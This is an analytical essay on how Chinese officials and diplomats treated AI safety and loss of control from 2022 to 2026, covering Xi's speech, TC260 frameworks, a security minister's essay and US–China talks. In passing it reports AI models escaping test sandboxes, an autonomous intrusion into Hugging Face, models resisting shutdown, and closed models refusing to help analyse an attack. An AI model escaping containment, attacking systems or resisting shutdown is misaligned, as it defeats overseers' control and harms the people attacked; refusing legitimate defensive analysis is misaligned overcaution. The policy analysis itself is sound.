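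Two days after the speech, Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) gave technological ethics, data security and systems of regulation as examples of "inherent and secondary" risks, without sorting them into the two types. Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published in the People's Daily on 1 December, put hallucination, data abuse and deepfakes among the "inherent and application" risks. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, placed the harm that follows when a system gets out of control among the secondary ones. This is evidence against reading "inherent" as code for loss of control. TC260's September framework does list uncontrolled behaviour as a flaw in models, but it also counts a cut-off chip supply among the risks inherent to AI.

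The commentaries are better evidence of the intended audience. The foreign ministry's English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the clause on human control and the objection about national security but omits the line on loss of control. Xinhua's English transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), includes it. Xinhua's Chinese commentary quotes the line near the top and later refers to preventing AI from escaping control and turning against human welfare. This suggests that Chinese officials did not use this language mainly to impress foreigners, since the ministry cut it from the version that busy foreigners were most likely to read.

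The same commentary says that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting shackles on its development. It also argues that artificial technology barriers "increase risks" (增加风险), which makes the complaint about American restrictions a claim about safety.

### Arcesati, Lu and Schaefer on the speech

Arcesati warned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is narrower, and Arcesati took it to mean AI systems running amok. According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known mention of such a risk specifically for AI.

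Even so, Arcesati did not think the speech showed that Chinese leaders worry about alignment the way foreign safety researchers do. In an essay published the day before in the party's leading theory journal, human control seemed to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI, a broader and vaguer aim than preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone. A government could pursue that aim by limiting how much schools and courts rely on chatbots, without ever testing a model for signs of resistance.

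Lu was more inclined to see a change, which she called subtle but meaningful. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a catch-all phrase. The order of Xi's points partly supports this, since governance came last of five in January and risk came second of four in July.

Lu's explanation is that Chinese models had caught up. While they lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Once Chinese models approached the frontier, the dangers became more immediate, and a country that wanted to lead on AI governance had to engage with concerns that others shared. This explanation is quite plausible. In August, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The incident came after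 the speech, so it cannot have prompted it, but it shows that Chinese developers now had the problem too.

The theory fits the lower-ranking texts less well. Zhang spoke of risks beyond human control in 2023, and TC260 described AI seizing power in 2024, when Chinese models were well behind. Lu's theory can still explain why the subject reached Xi when it did. Lu also left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that applications run on.

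Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made the most testable prediction, that regulation would tighten, most likely through more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Schaefer also noted that Xi had recommitted China to open-source AI despite the growing risks of releasing powerful models, because cheap open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Tighter release rules would conflict with that commitment, because a regulator that takes testing seriously will sooner or later want to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

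China took some steps towards binding rules, some of them before the speech. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. By August the authorities had commissioned a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agents, according to a People's Daily commentary by Meng Fanzhe, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026). Such a standard would bind companies, unlike TC260's frameworks.

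Legislation looked further off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, addressed a UN dialogue in Xi'an on 27 August (Sun 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). According to The Straits Times, Sun said at a UN meeting that month that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Research is only an early step, and a general AI law has already dropped out of the State Council's plans.

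### A Chinese lesson from an American escape

Meng's commentary took its title from Xi's horse metaphor and discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Meng wrote that the models had got out of control (失控) during an internal safety test, escaped their isolated environment and carried out an intrusion from start to finish without instructions. Meng concluded that governance had not kept up with technology. The party's main newspaper had thus clearly described loss of control as something that had already happened.

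Meng also concluded that open models can strengthen safety, and that the more people examine code, the fewer risks go unnoticed. In Meng's account, several closed models had refused to help analyse the attack because of their safety guardrails, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they ran on their own machines, to finish the analysis. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face gave the same account.

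That argument is partly right, because defenders do need tools that will examine malicious code. But a model's dangerous behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. Attackers can also remove the guardrails from an open model, as TC260 had been warning since 2025. In Meng's account the American system fails and the Chinese one helps, as one would expect from a government seeking advantage. A government worried about the risks would also publish this kind of commentary about China's Kimi K3.

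### Calls for a slowdown and Chen Yixin's six risks

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI), called on the industry to slow its work on the most advanced systems. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. Anthropic's researchers had warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

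That Sunday, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay in China Cyberspace (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the essay's title, which Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) translates as a call to "build a strong security barrier" for AI. The six risks below follow the Chinese wording in Gelonghui's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

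| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systemic effects on political security | Deepfakes, machine-made rumours and bot accounts that spread them | "Hostile forces" |
| 2. Upheaval in cyber attack and defence | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it faster to find and exploit flaws | Some countries and organisations |
| 3. Theft and leaking of secrets on a larger scale | AI-assisted spying, Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign products, insecure open-source agents | Foreign spies, careless users, faulty tools |
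| 4. Monopoly that unbalances technological development | Entity lists, technology controls, control of standards, closed-source ecosystems | "Relevant countries" with a lead in AI |
| 5. Structural shocks to the governance of society | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability for automated decisions | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
| 6. A fundamental change in warfare | AI for intelligence, targeting and decisions in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Armed forces that use AI better |

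None of the six is about an AI system escaping human control. The second comes closest to frontier risk because it concerns severe harm from the most capable models, but in Chen's account people direct the attacks. The omission is striking two months after Xi's speech and with the Hugging Face break-in widely known. It may reflect Chen's job more than Chen's beliefs, since a counter-intelligence service looks for enemies, not runaway agents. But one of the most powerful people responsible for "AI *anquan*" still put political security first.

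Chen's fourth risk is a blunt complaint. Chen wrote that countries use lists such as the Entity List, an American instrument, in the name of "safeguarding national security". Xi had made the same objection in July, without the examples. The version for officials at home was again harsher than the English one. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) omits the names of the American models and calls the lists "restrictions" by "some countries".

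Much of what Chen proposed would help against loss of control anyway. According to China Daily, Chen wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering the research, development and use of AI. Extending the law to research would matter a good deal, because the 2023 rules exempt models that a company has not offered to the public. But Chen also asked for more research into chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, Chen treats innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the baseline, the same order TC260 uses.

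The essay was probably not written as an answer to Amodei. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, found no sign that Chen had coordinated its publication with the American calls, and a minister's long essay in an official magazine almost certainly takes more than a weekend to prepare.

### What the foreign ministry condemned

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered the Americans on Monday 14 September, the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, when a reporter asked about them. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's English report.

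Guo's Chinese phrase was 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which doesn't specify the threat. The translation "fear-mongering" makes it sound as though he thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, the reporter asked about American companies that called China's AI development a threat to the United States. In that version, Guo was rejecting the idea that *China* is dangerous and said nothing about whether AI is. In Xinhua's Chinese report (2026), the reporter brings up the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down. Both subjects were evidently under discussion, and Guo used one phrase for both.

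Guo also never explicitly opposed slowing AI down. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, interprets the reply as a dismissal of the proposal. This is a reasonable inference, because Guo could have welcomed the proposal but instead called for "open and inclusive development". The Global Times, a party-run newspaper, was more direct and called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported.

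Guo was repeating an established complaint. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

### Accepting the danger and refusing the remedy

Within two days, Beijing published a long warning about AI risk from its security minister and a framework describing models that resist shutdown, and dismissed American calls for caution. These positions are consistent, because a government can believe that AI might escape control without believing that a slowdown is the right response. Xi had already addressed the question of a slowdown in July, when he asked for safeguards that keep pace with rapid AI development.

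Guo neither thanked the three American companies for offering to slow down nor tried to hold them to the offer. This fits poorly with the theory that Chinese officials talk about safety in order to slow the leading country, because an official with that aim would naturally have done both.

The theory can still be defended. Amodei wanted to go slower but also thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Going slower without giving China the lead requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or under compulsion, and chip controls are the obvious way to compel it. Chinese officials had spent four years objecting to those controls, so they had good reason to interpret his position as a proposal for containment, as the Global Times did. On this view, Beijing was rejecting the terms and might accept a slowdown that left it no further behind.

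But Beijing may oppose a slowdown no matter who proposes it. The priority on innovation also appears in texts that don't mention Americans, including TC260's frameworks, and the party has linked falling behind with danger since at least 2023. Xinhua attributes the argument about a Chinese lead only to Amodei, but Guo was no less critical of Altman and Musk. A better test would be a proposal to slow down from the UN or senior Chinese scientists that didn't mention a Chinese threat. If the foreign ministry dismissed that too, containment would not be its main objection.

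The September reply is also hard to read as a reaction to Washington. The calls to slow down came from companies, and Trump dismissed the same warnings to protect the American lead, The Straits Times reported. The Chinese and US governments were closer to each other on whether to slow down than either was to Anthropic.

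## Talks with Washington on AI risk from 2023 to 2026

Twelve days after the foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' warnings, the Chinese and US governments announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. It was the most practical result of three years of occasional talks. The talks show how China acts more directly than any Chinese text can, because an angry government can refuse to attend. If chip controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate on AI risk, Chinese refusals should come after the US tightens those controls.

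Chinese officials never openly refused or broke off AI talks over chips. They had few chances to do so, because only two formal rounds are known to have taken place, in May 2024 and September 2026. The other meetings in the table were summits.

| Meeting | Latest US chip move | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Controls widened a month earlier | Agreed to government talks on AI |
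| Geneva, May 2024 | Huawei's suppliers lost licences a week earlier | Attended, and objected to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | No major change for a year | Agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales allowed since January | Hosted a summit that achieved little on AI |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | Held an AI dialogue and agreed to an incident channel |
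| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rented chips restricted three days earlier | Met as planned and called for coordination on AI risk |

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside on 15 November 2023, the same week that the widened chip rules took effect, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese readout lists the talks alongside a working group on drugs and the resumption of military contacts, and does not mention risk. It also records Xi's complaint that American technology restrictions deprive the Chinese people of their right to development.

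Officials took six months to arrange the talks. A week before they began, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips to Huawei. Beijing objected but still sent a delegation to the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese side raised them anyway. Each government's account of the meeting mentioned only its own complaint. China's foreign ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and said China had stated its "stern position" (严正立场) on American "restrictions and suppression" (限制打压) in AI. The White House called the meeting candid and constructive, and said the American side had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China.

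This is the clearest case of Beijing raising chip controls in talks on AI risk. Beijing did not publicly make the talks conditional on changes to the controls, and it did not obtain any changes.

The Chinese foreign ministry seems to have seen the meeting largely as a matter of managing relations with Washington, since Yang Tao, who ran its department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, while the Americans sent officials who specialised in technology. The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI that year.

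No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither side announced a suspension or blamed the chip controls, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether one side quietly refused or both lacked interest.

### The arms control talks that China did suspend

China was willing to refuse talks publicly. On 17 July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks on AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China had put off discussion of a new round of talks on arms control and non-proliferation. Lin blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier, the State Department had approved the sale to Taiwan of drones and missiles worth about $360 million.

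The nuclear arms control talks closely resembled the AI talks. They opened in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. In both cases the two governments met once, reached no agreement, and were discussing technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. Beijing publicly called off the arms control talks, whereas the governments simply did not hold a second round on AI.

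Four months later, with the arms control talks still suspended, Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include the statement on nuclear weapons, so it is better documented than much of what came later. An American arms control official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment that May, after the United States, Britain and France had made it themselves.

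The short statement did not explain what human control requires, such as whether an officer may rely on an AI system's warning of an incoming attack, and it gave neither side a way to check on the other. It is still evidence against the view that China refuses to discuss nuclear risk when relations are bad, because Xi himself agreed to it while refusing to let his officials hold arms control talks.

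Xi raised technology controls in Lima too, telling Biden that a major country should not behave with a "small yard, high fence" approach. Sixteen days later, Washington issued its December package of export controls on chipmaking tools and memory. The next day, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for chips and weapons. China used trade measures to retaliate for chip controls and did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

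### AI moves into the trade talks

For the next eighteen months the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk. Washington tightened its rules on the H20 chip in April 2025 and loosened them in July, but neither change led to talks. After Xi met Trump in South Korea that October, the Chinese readout mentioned AI only as one of several promising areas for cooperation. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety, which could explain the lack of talks even if China was willing to hold them.

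Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to set up a council on trade. The visit achieved little on AI. Stan wrote in a headline before their next summit that the last talks had "produced nothing".

By September 2026, Washington was the side asking for talks. On 7 September, when reporters asked about a possible AI dialogue, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject, as 邵 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

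Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The rest of the agenda was tariffs, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade deal.

Chinese diplomats had raised a trade grievance at the Geneva meeting on AI risk, but in New York AI risk was itself one item in a trade negotiation. The commerce ministry's summary does not mention chips, but Chinese officials could now raise them without interrupting a conversation about safety, because export controls are a normal subject for trade talks. The arrangement also makes the AI dialogue easier to use as leverage, since the officials who run it will also be handling the tariff dispute if the trade truce collapses.

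### The incident channel

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards that day to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

The results came out on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for incidents involving it. The differences are small but revealing:

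- **The name.** The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it.
- **The date.** In the American version the next exchange would happen "by" November 2026. In the Chinese version it would happen "in" November.

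Chinese accounts of the summit gave AI no special prominence. The foreign ministry's one-page readout gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and also covered tariffs and a planned memorandum on preventing military crises. The summit produced no major breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, considered such mechanisms valuable because they make the relationship's stability less dependent on the two leaders.

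Beijing continued to support the dialogue publicly but said little about how it would work. On 28 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the AI dialogue, while insisting on a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Ten days later a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the reporter to "the competent department" (主管部门), according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026), so the foreign ministry, which had led in Geneva, was apparently no longer in charge.

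Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions subject to human judgement. The direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. The dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an AI agent built by an American company broke into Chinese computers on its own, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. An alert could prevent that mistake even if neither country made its models safer.

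EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week after the speech that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would surely count if the target were Chinese. It is much harder to say whether Beijing would have to report an escape like Kimi K3's from a British test environment.

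### Three accounts of Shenzhen

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October AI cooperation was being discussed as a possible result of the next summit. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.

That afternoon in Beijing, a reporter asked Mao whether a separate American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. Mao objected to ideological lines and "exclusive circles" in AI, then said that the two sides remained in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). It was still the middle of the night in Washington, so Mao was almost certainly not replying to the chip rule. But the answer shows the usual Chinese practice of criticizing American technology policy and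 then giving an assurance that the talks would go on.

The summit went ahead on 19 November. What did it agree on AI? That depends on who is describing it.

Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition", so the agreement binds neither side. His remarks were a limited change of tone from September, since at Shenzhen he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

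The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

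The Chinese account contains neither commitment. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which the CAC reposted, Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence at the end of a long paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Xi said China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had used the wording of the last clause in 2023 and again in July. The readout does not mention guardrails, military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel. It uses "super intelligence" (超级智能) once, when reporting what Trump said, and uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's remarks.

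| Point | Trump | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, but undefined | Not his main point | Absent |
| Humans in military decisions | Not in the NBC remarks | Agreed | Absent |
| Human control of AI in general | Not in the NBC remarks | Expected as a subject for the dialogue | Called for by Xi |
| Chips | No breakthrough | Trump took a "very firm line" | Absent |

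Trump, Bessent and Xinhua may all be describing the same brief exchange. Xi could have repeated the formula about human control, Trump could have agreed, and Bessent could have understood it as the military version. If so, what they agreed on was probably close to the Chinese wording. It is safest to treat only that wording as agreed, because Beijing has put nothing more in writing.

The readout is also mild about chips, even though it came three days after a new US chip rule. Under the spiral model, one would expect something sharper. Xi asked for better communication on trade and for each side to address the other's concerns. He had criticised protectionism in a speech to the Asia-Pacific summit the day before.

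### Whether the November dialogue happened

There is no public sign that the AI dialogue met in November, and by early December neither government appears to have announced a session. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri called the agreement a good first step and wanted it to lead to rules on what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The article's caption still gave November as the date of the next dialogue.

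Washington could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, because Bessent had said before the summit that the meeting itself would "advance" the dialogue. The Chinese wording makes that harder to argue, since the State Council had announced an exchange between the two sides in a named dialogue and the Shenzhen readout does not mention such a dialogue.

There is little reason to think that Beijing quietly put the dialogue off in protest at the new chip rule, although this is possible and the spiral model predicts a missed meeting soon after such a rule. The foreign ministry had been vague about the date since early October, long before the rule, and Xi asked for more communication on AI after it came out. A crowded month of trade talks and summits would explain a delay just as well. A quiet refusal will look more likely if the dialogue still hasn't taken place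 after the leaders' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December, while trade talks carry on as normal.

### Why Taiwan stopped one set of talks and chips did not stop the other

The obvious explanation, and the one Beijing gives, is that China considers Taiwan a core interest. Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had ruined the atmosphere for arms control. On this view, chip controls are a serious irritant but matter less than Taiwan. The Shenzhen readout fits this explanation, since Xi warned that American conduct on Taiwan could cause a major setback in relations but gave no such warning about technology.

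But Chinese leaders do not always put chips in a lower category. At Woodside, Xi said American technology restrictions violated China's right to development, and in Lima he told Biden that this right was one of China's four "red lines". If crossing a red line were enough to end talks, the December 2024 export controls should have ended the talks on AI.

A better explanation starts with what Washington wanted from China in each set of talks. In the arms control talks, it wanted Beijing to be more open about a nuclear arsenal that was growing quickly but still far smaller than the American one. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in mid-2024, when the United States had about 3,700. Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. Beijing had little to gain from the talks, and the arms sales gave it a reason to leave.

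The AI talks required much less of China and offered it more. They treated China as one of two leading AI powers, a status Beijing wants, and in Geneva China could complain about chips directly to the officials who defended the controls. It would have lost that chance by walking out. Since September 2026 the talks have also been part of a trade negotiation in which China wants lower tariffs.

Beijing could also answer chip controls by restricting exports of metals and rare earths or blocking H200 chips at customs, and either measure hurts American companies more than skipping talks in Geneva would. It had no similar way to answer arms sales to Taiwan, which may be why diplomats used the talks to respond to those sales.

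American caution also made the record calmer than it might have been. In 2023 US officials wanted to avoid publishing chip rules just before the Woodside summit. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Caixin reported that the United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 24 November, or shortly before, once the summit was over. If Washington held back the moves most likely to provoke a walkout, the lack of walkouts is weaker evidence of Beijing's tolerance.

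Shenzhen is the main exception, because the tightening came first there. But Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and cancelling a meeting with his most important guest would have embarrassed him, so he would have done it only if he very badly wanted to punish Washington.

### Whether anything was at stake

A sceptic would say that none of this tests reactivity, because China had nothing to lose by taking part. One formal round in Geneva produced no agreement. The nuclear statement ruled out something that neither government had said it wanted to do. The guardrails have no definition, and nobody has publicly explained how the incident channel would work. Almost everything China agreed to required no sacrifice, so its agreement is weak evidence of its intentions.

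Beijing's attendance at the talks with Washington does not show that it worries about AI, and neither does its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration.

The thin results of the AI talks are a less convincing explanation of why China stayed. If the talks were worth little, China would have lost little by cancelling them, and doing so would have been a convenient way to protest against the chip controls. Beijing did cancel the arms control talks in protest, and they had achieved nothing either. Thin results therefore cannot explain by themselves why one set of talks ended with a public announcement and the other did not. China's attendance at talks that required almost nothing of it is also poor evidence of how it would treat an agreement that obliged Chinese companies to delay a model or let Americans examine their tests.

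Bessent's plans would carry more risk for China. Comparing methods for testing models before release would reveal something about what each country can detect, and perhaps what it cannot. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so Chinese officials have reason to wonder how Washington would use whatever they disclosed. The incident channel could become the riskiest commitment, because using it as intended would require a Chinese official to tell the government that restricts China's access to chips that a Chinese model had got out of control.

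## Whether official attention rose or fell across the seven cases

Official attention to AI safety rose between October 2022 and late 2026. The rise is clearest in texts written for Chinese officials and engineers. Diplomats were already calling for human control of AI in 2022, and their emphasis on AI safety has risen and fallen since. Almost none of the new wording on frontier risk has become a rule that regulators can enforce against a company.

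The seven cases cover twelve texts and a series of talks. The last column gives the most recent American move on chips before each one.

| Case | Text | Issuer and rank | Main audience | On frontier risk | Grievance clause | Latest US chip move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interim Measures, July 2023 | CAC and six other bodies; binding rule | Companies | Nothing | No | First controls, nine months before |
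| 2 | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign ministry, announced by Xi; diplomatic | Foreign governments | AI must stay under human control | Yes, including supply chains | Controls widened the day before |
| 2 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; diplomatic | Foreign governments | "Catastrophic" harm; problems of control | No | Controls widened two weeks before |
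| 3 | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee; highest party text | The whole party and state | Orders supervision of AI *anquan*; no specific harm | Not in the AI clause | Huawei's suppliers lost licences ten weeks before |
| 4 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260; voluntary | Engineers and compliance staff | One sentence on uncontrollable AI; weapons misuse | Yes | The same, four months before |
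| 4 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260; voluntary | The same | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Unclear | H20 sales reopened two months before |
| 4 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260; voluntary | The same | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown | Yes | H200 sales allowed eight months before |
| 5 | Politburo session, April 2025 | Politburo; very high | Officials | "Unprecedented" risks; no specific harm | No | H20 restricted 11 days before |
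| 5 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Foreign ministry; diplomatic | Foreign governments | Testing and emergencies; no clause on human control | Barely | H20 sales reopened less than two weeks before |
| 6 | Politburo session, January 2026 | Politburo; very high | Officials | Technology in general getting out of control | None reported | H200 terms published 17 days before |
| 6 | Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | General secretary; very high | Foreign guests | Measures against loss of control | Mild | H200 sales allowed six months before |
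| 6 | Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Security minister | Officials | Powerful hacking models; nothing on runaway AI | Yes, blunt | H200 sales allowed eight months before |
| 7 | Talks with Washington, 2023 to 2026 | Leaders and senior officials | The US government | Nuclear weapons; a channel for AI incidents | Raised in Geneva and Lima | From a week before Geneva to three days before Shenzhen |

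### The trend by rank and by audience

Top party officials started from Xi's old formula about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. The Politburo gave risk one clause in April 2023. The Central Committee ordered a supervision system in 2024, and Xi spent a whole paragraph on risk in April 2025. The January 2026 session gave risk less space, though its subject was future industries in general. The wording became more specific, from unspecified "risk" in 2023 to loss of control of AI in July 2026.

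Attention from ministries rose later and less evenly. The CAC's 2023 rules contained nothing on frontier risk, but its May 2026 guidelines on agents listed "operational loss of control". In March 2026 the industry minister singled out safety at a press conference and said that AI must remain under people's control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). By 10 September Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Yet Chen's essay, published that month, did not mention runaway AI.

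In the diplomatic series, by contrast, attention to AI safety was already high in the 2022 paper on AI ethics and peaked in Ambassador Zhang's speech of July 2023. It fell in the Initiative and again in the Action Plan. Then in September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported, and warned about an arms race in autonomous weapons. The language in Xi's 2026 speech was roughly as strong as it had been in 2023. Someone who read only the diplomatic statements could reasonably conclude that little had changed in four years.

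If Chinese officials talked about safety mainly to impress foreigners, one would expect the reverse, with diplomatic texts pulling ahead of domestic ones.

Grievance clauses don't follow this division. Five of the twelve texts clearly contain one, including two TC260 frameworks and a minister's essay for domestic readers.

### What the published counts measure

Could one skip the close reading and count documents? Several researchers have, and their numbers point in different directions.

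*Structural consistency in AI governance* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers 54 AI policies that China's central government issued between 2016 and August 2025. The number per year peaked in 2018 and again in 2021. Both peaks came before the October 2022 chip controls, so by this measure official attention to AI fell after the controls, but people who follow the subject don't believe it did.

The result comes from how the documents were chosen. The study covers formal plans, opinions and notices that were still in force, and excludes leaders' speeches and meeting summaries, which are much of the best evidence for what top leaders think. It also merges all 54 documents into one file before counting words, so its finding that "security" is a fairly common word and "risk" a marginal one is not broken down by date. The ranking of issuers also takes some judgement, since the study attributes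 the Initiative to the CAC, although the foreign ministry also published it. *Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies* applied the same kind of analysis to a larger set of 115 policies.

A much larger count has the opposite problem. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) trained a language model to compare an earlier and a later Chinese directive and judge whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier policy, or concerns something else. They applied it to pairs of AI-related documents from 1980 to 2024. Of these pairs, 716 came from the Hu Jintao years and 65,311 from the Xi years.

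The ninety-fold rise mainly reflects how often Chinese governments now issue documents about AI. Such a count would rise for any topic within AI, including safety, subsidies and school curricula. Provinces produced nearly all the pairs. Jilin, which is not a major centre of AI research, accounts for more than a quarter of the provincial total, and its later documents almost never changed anything.

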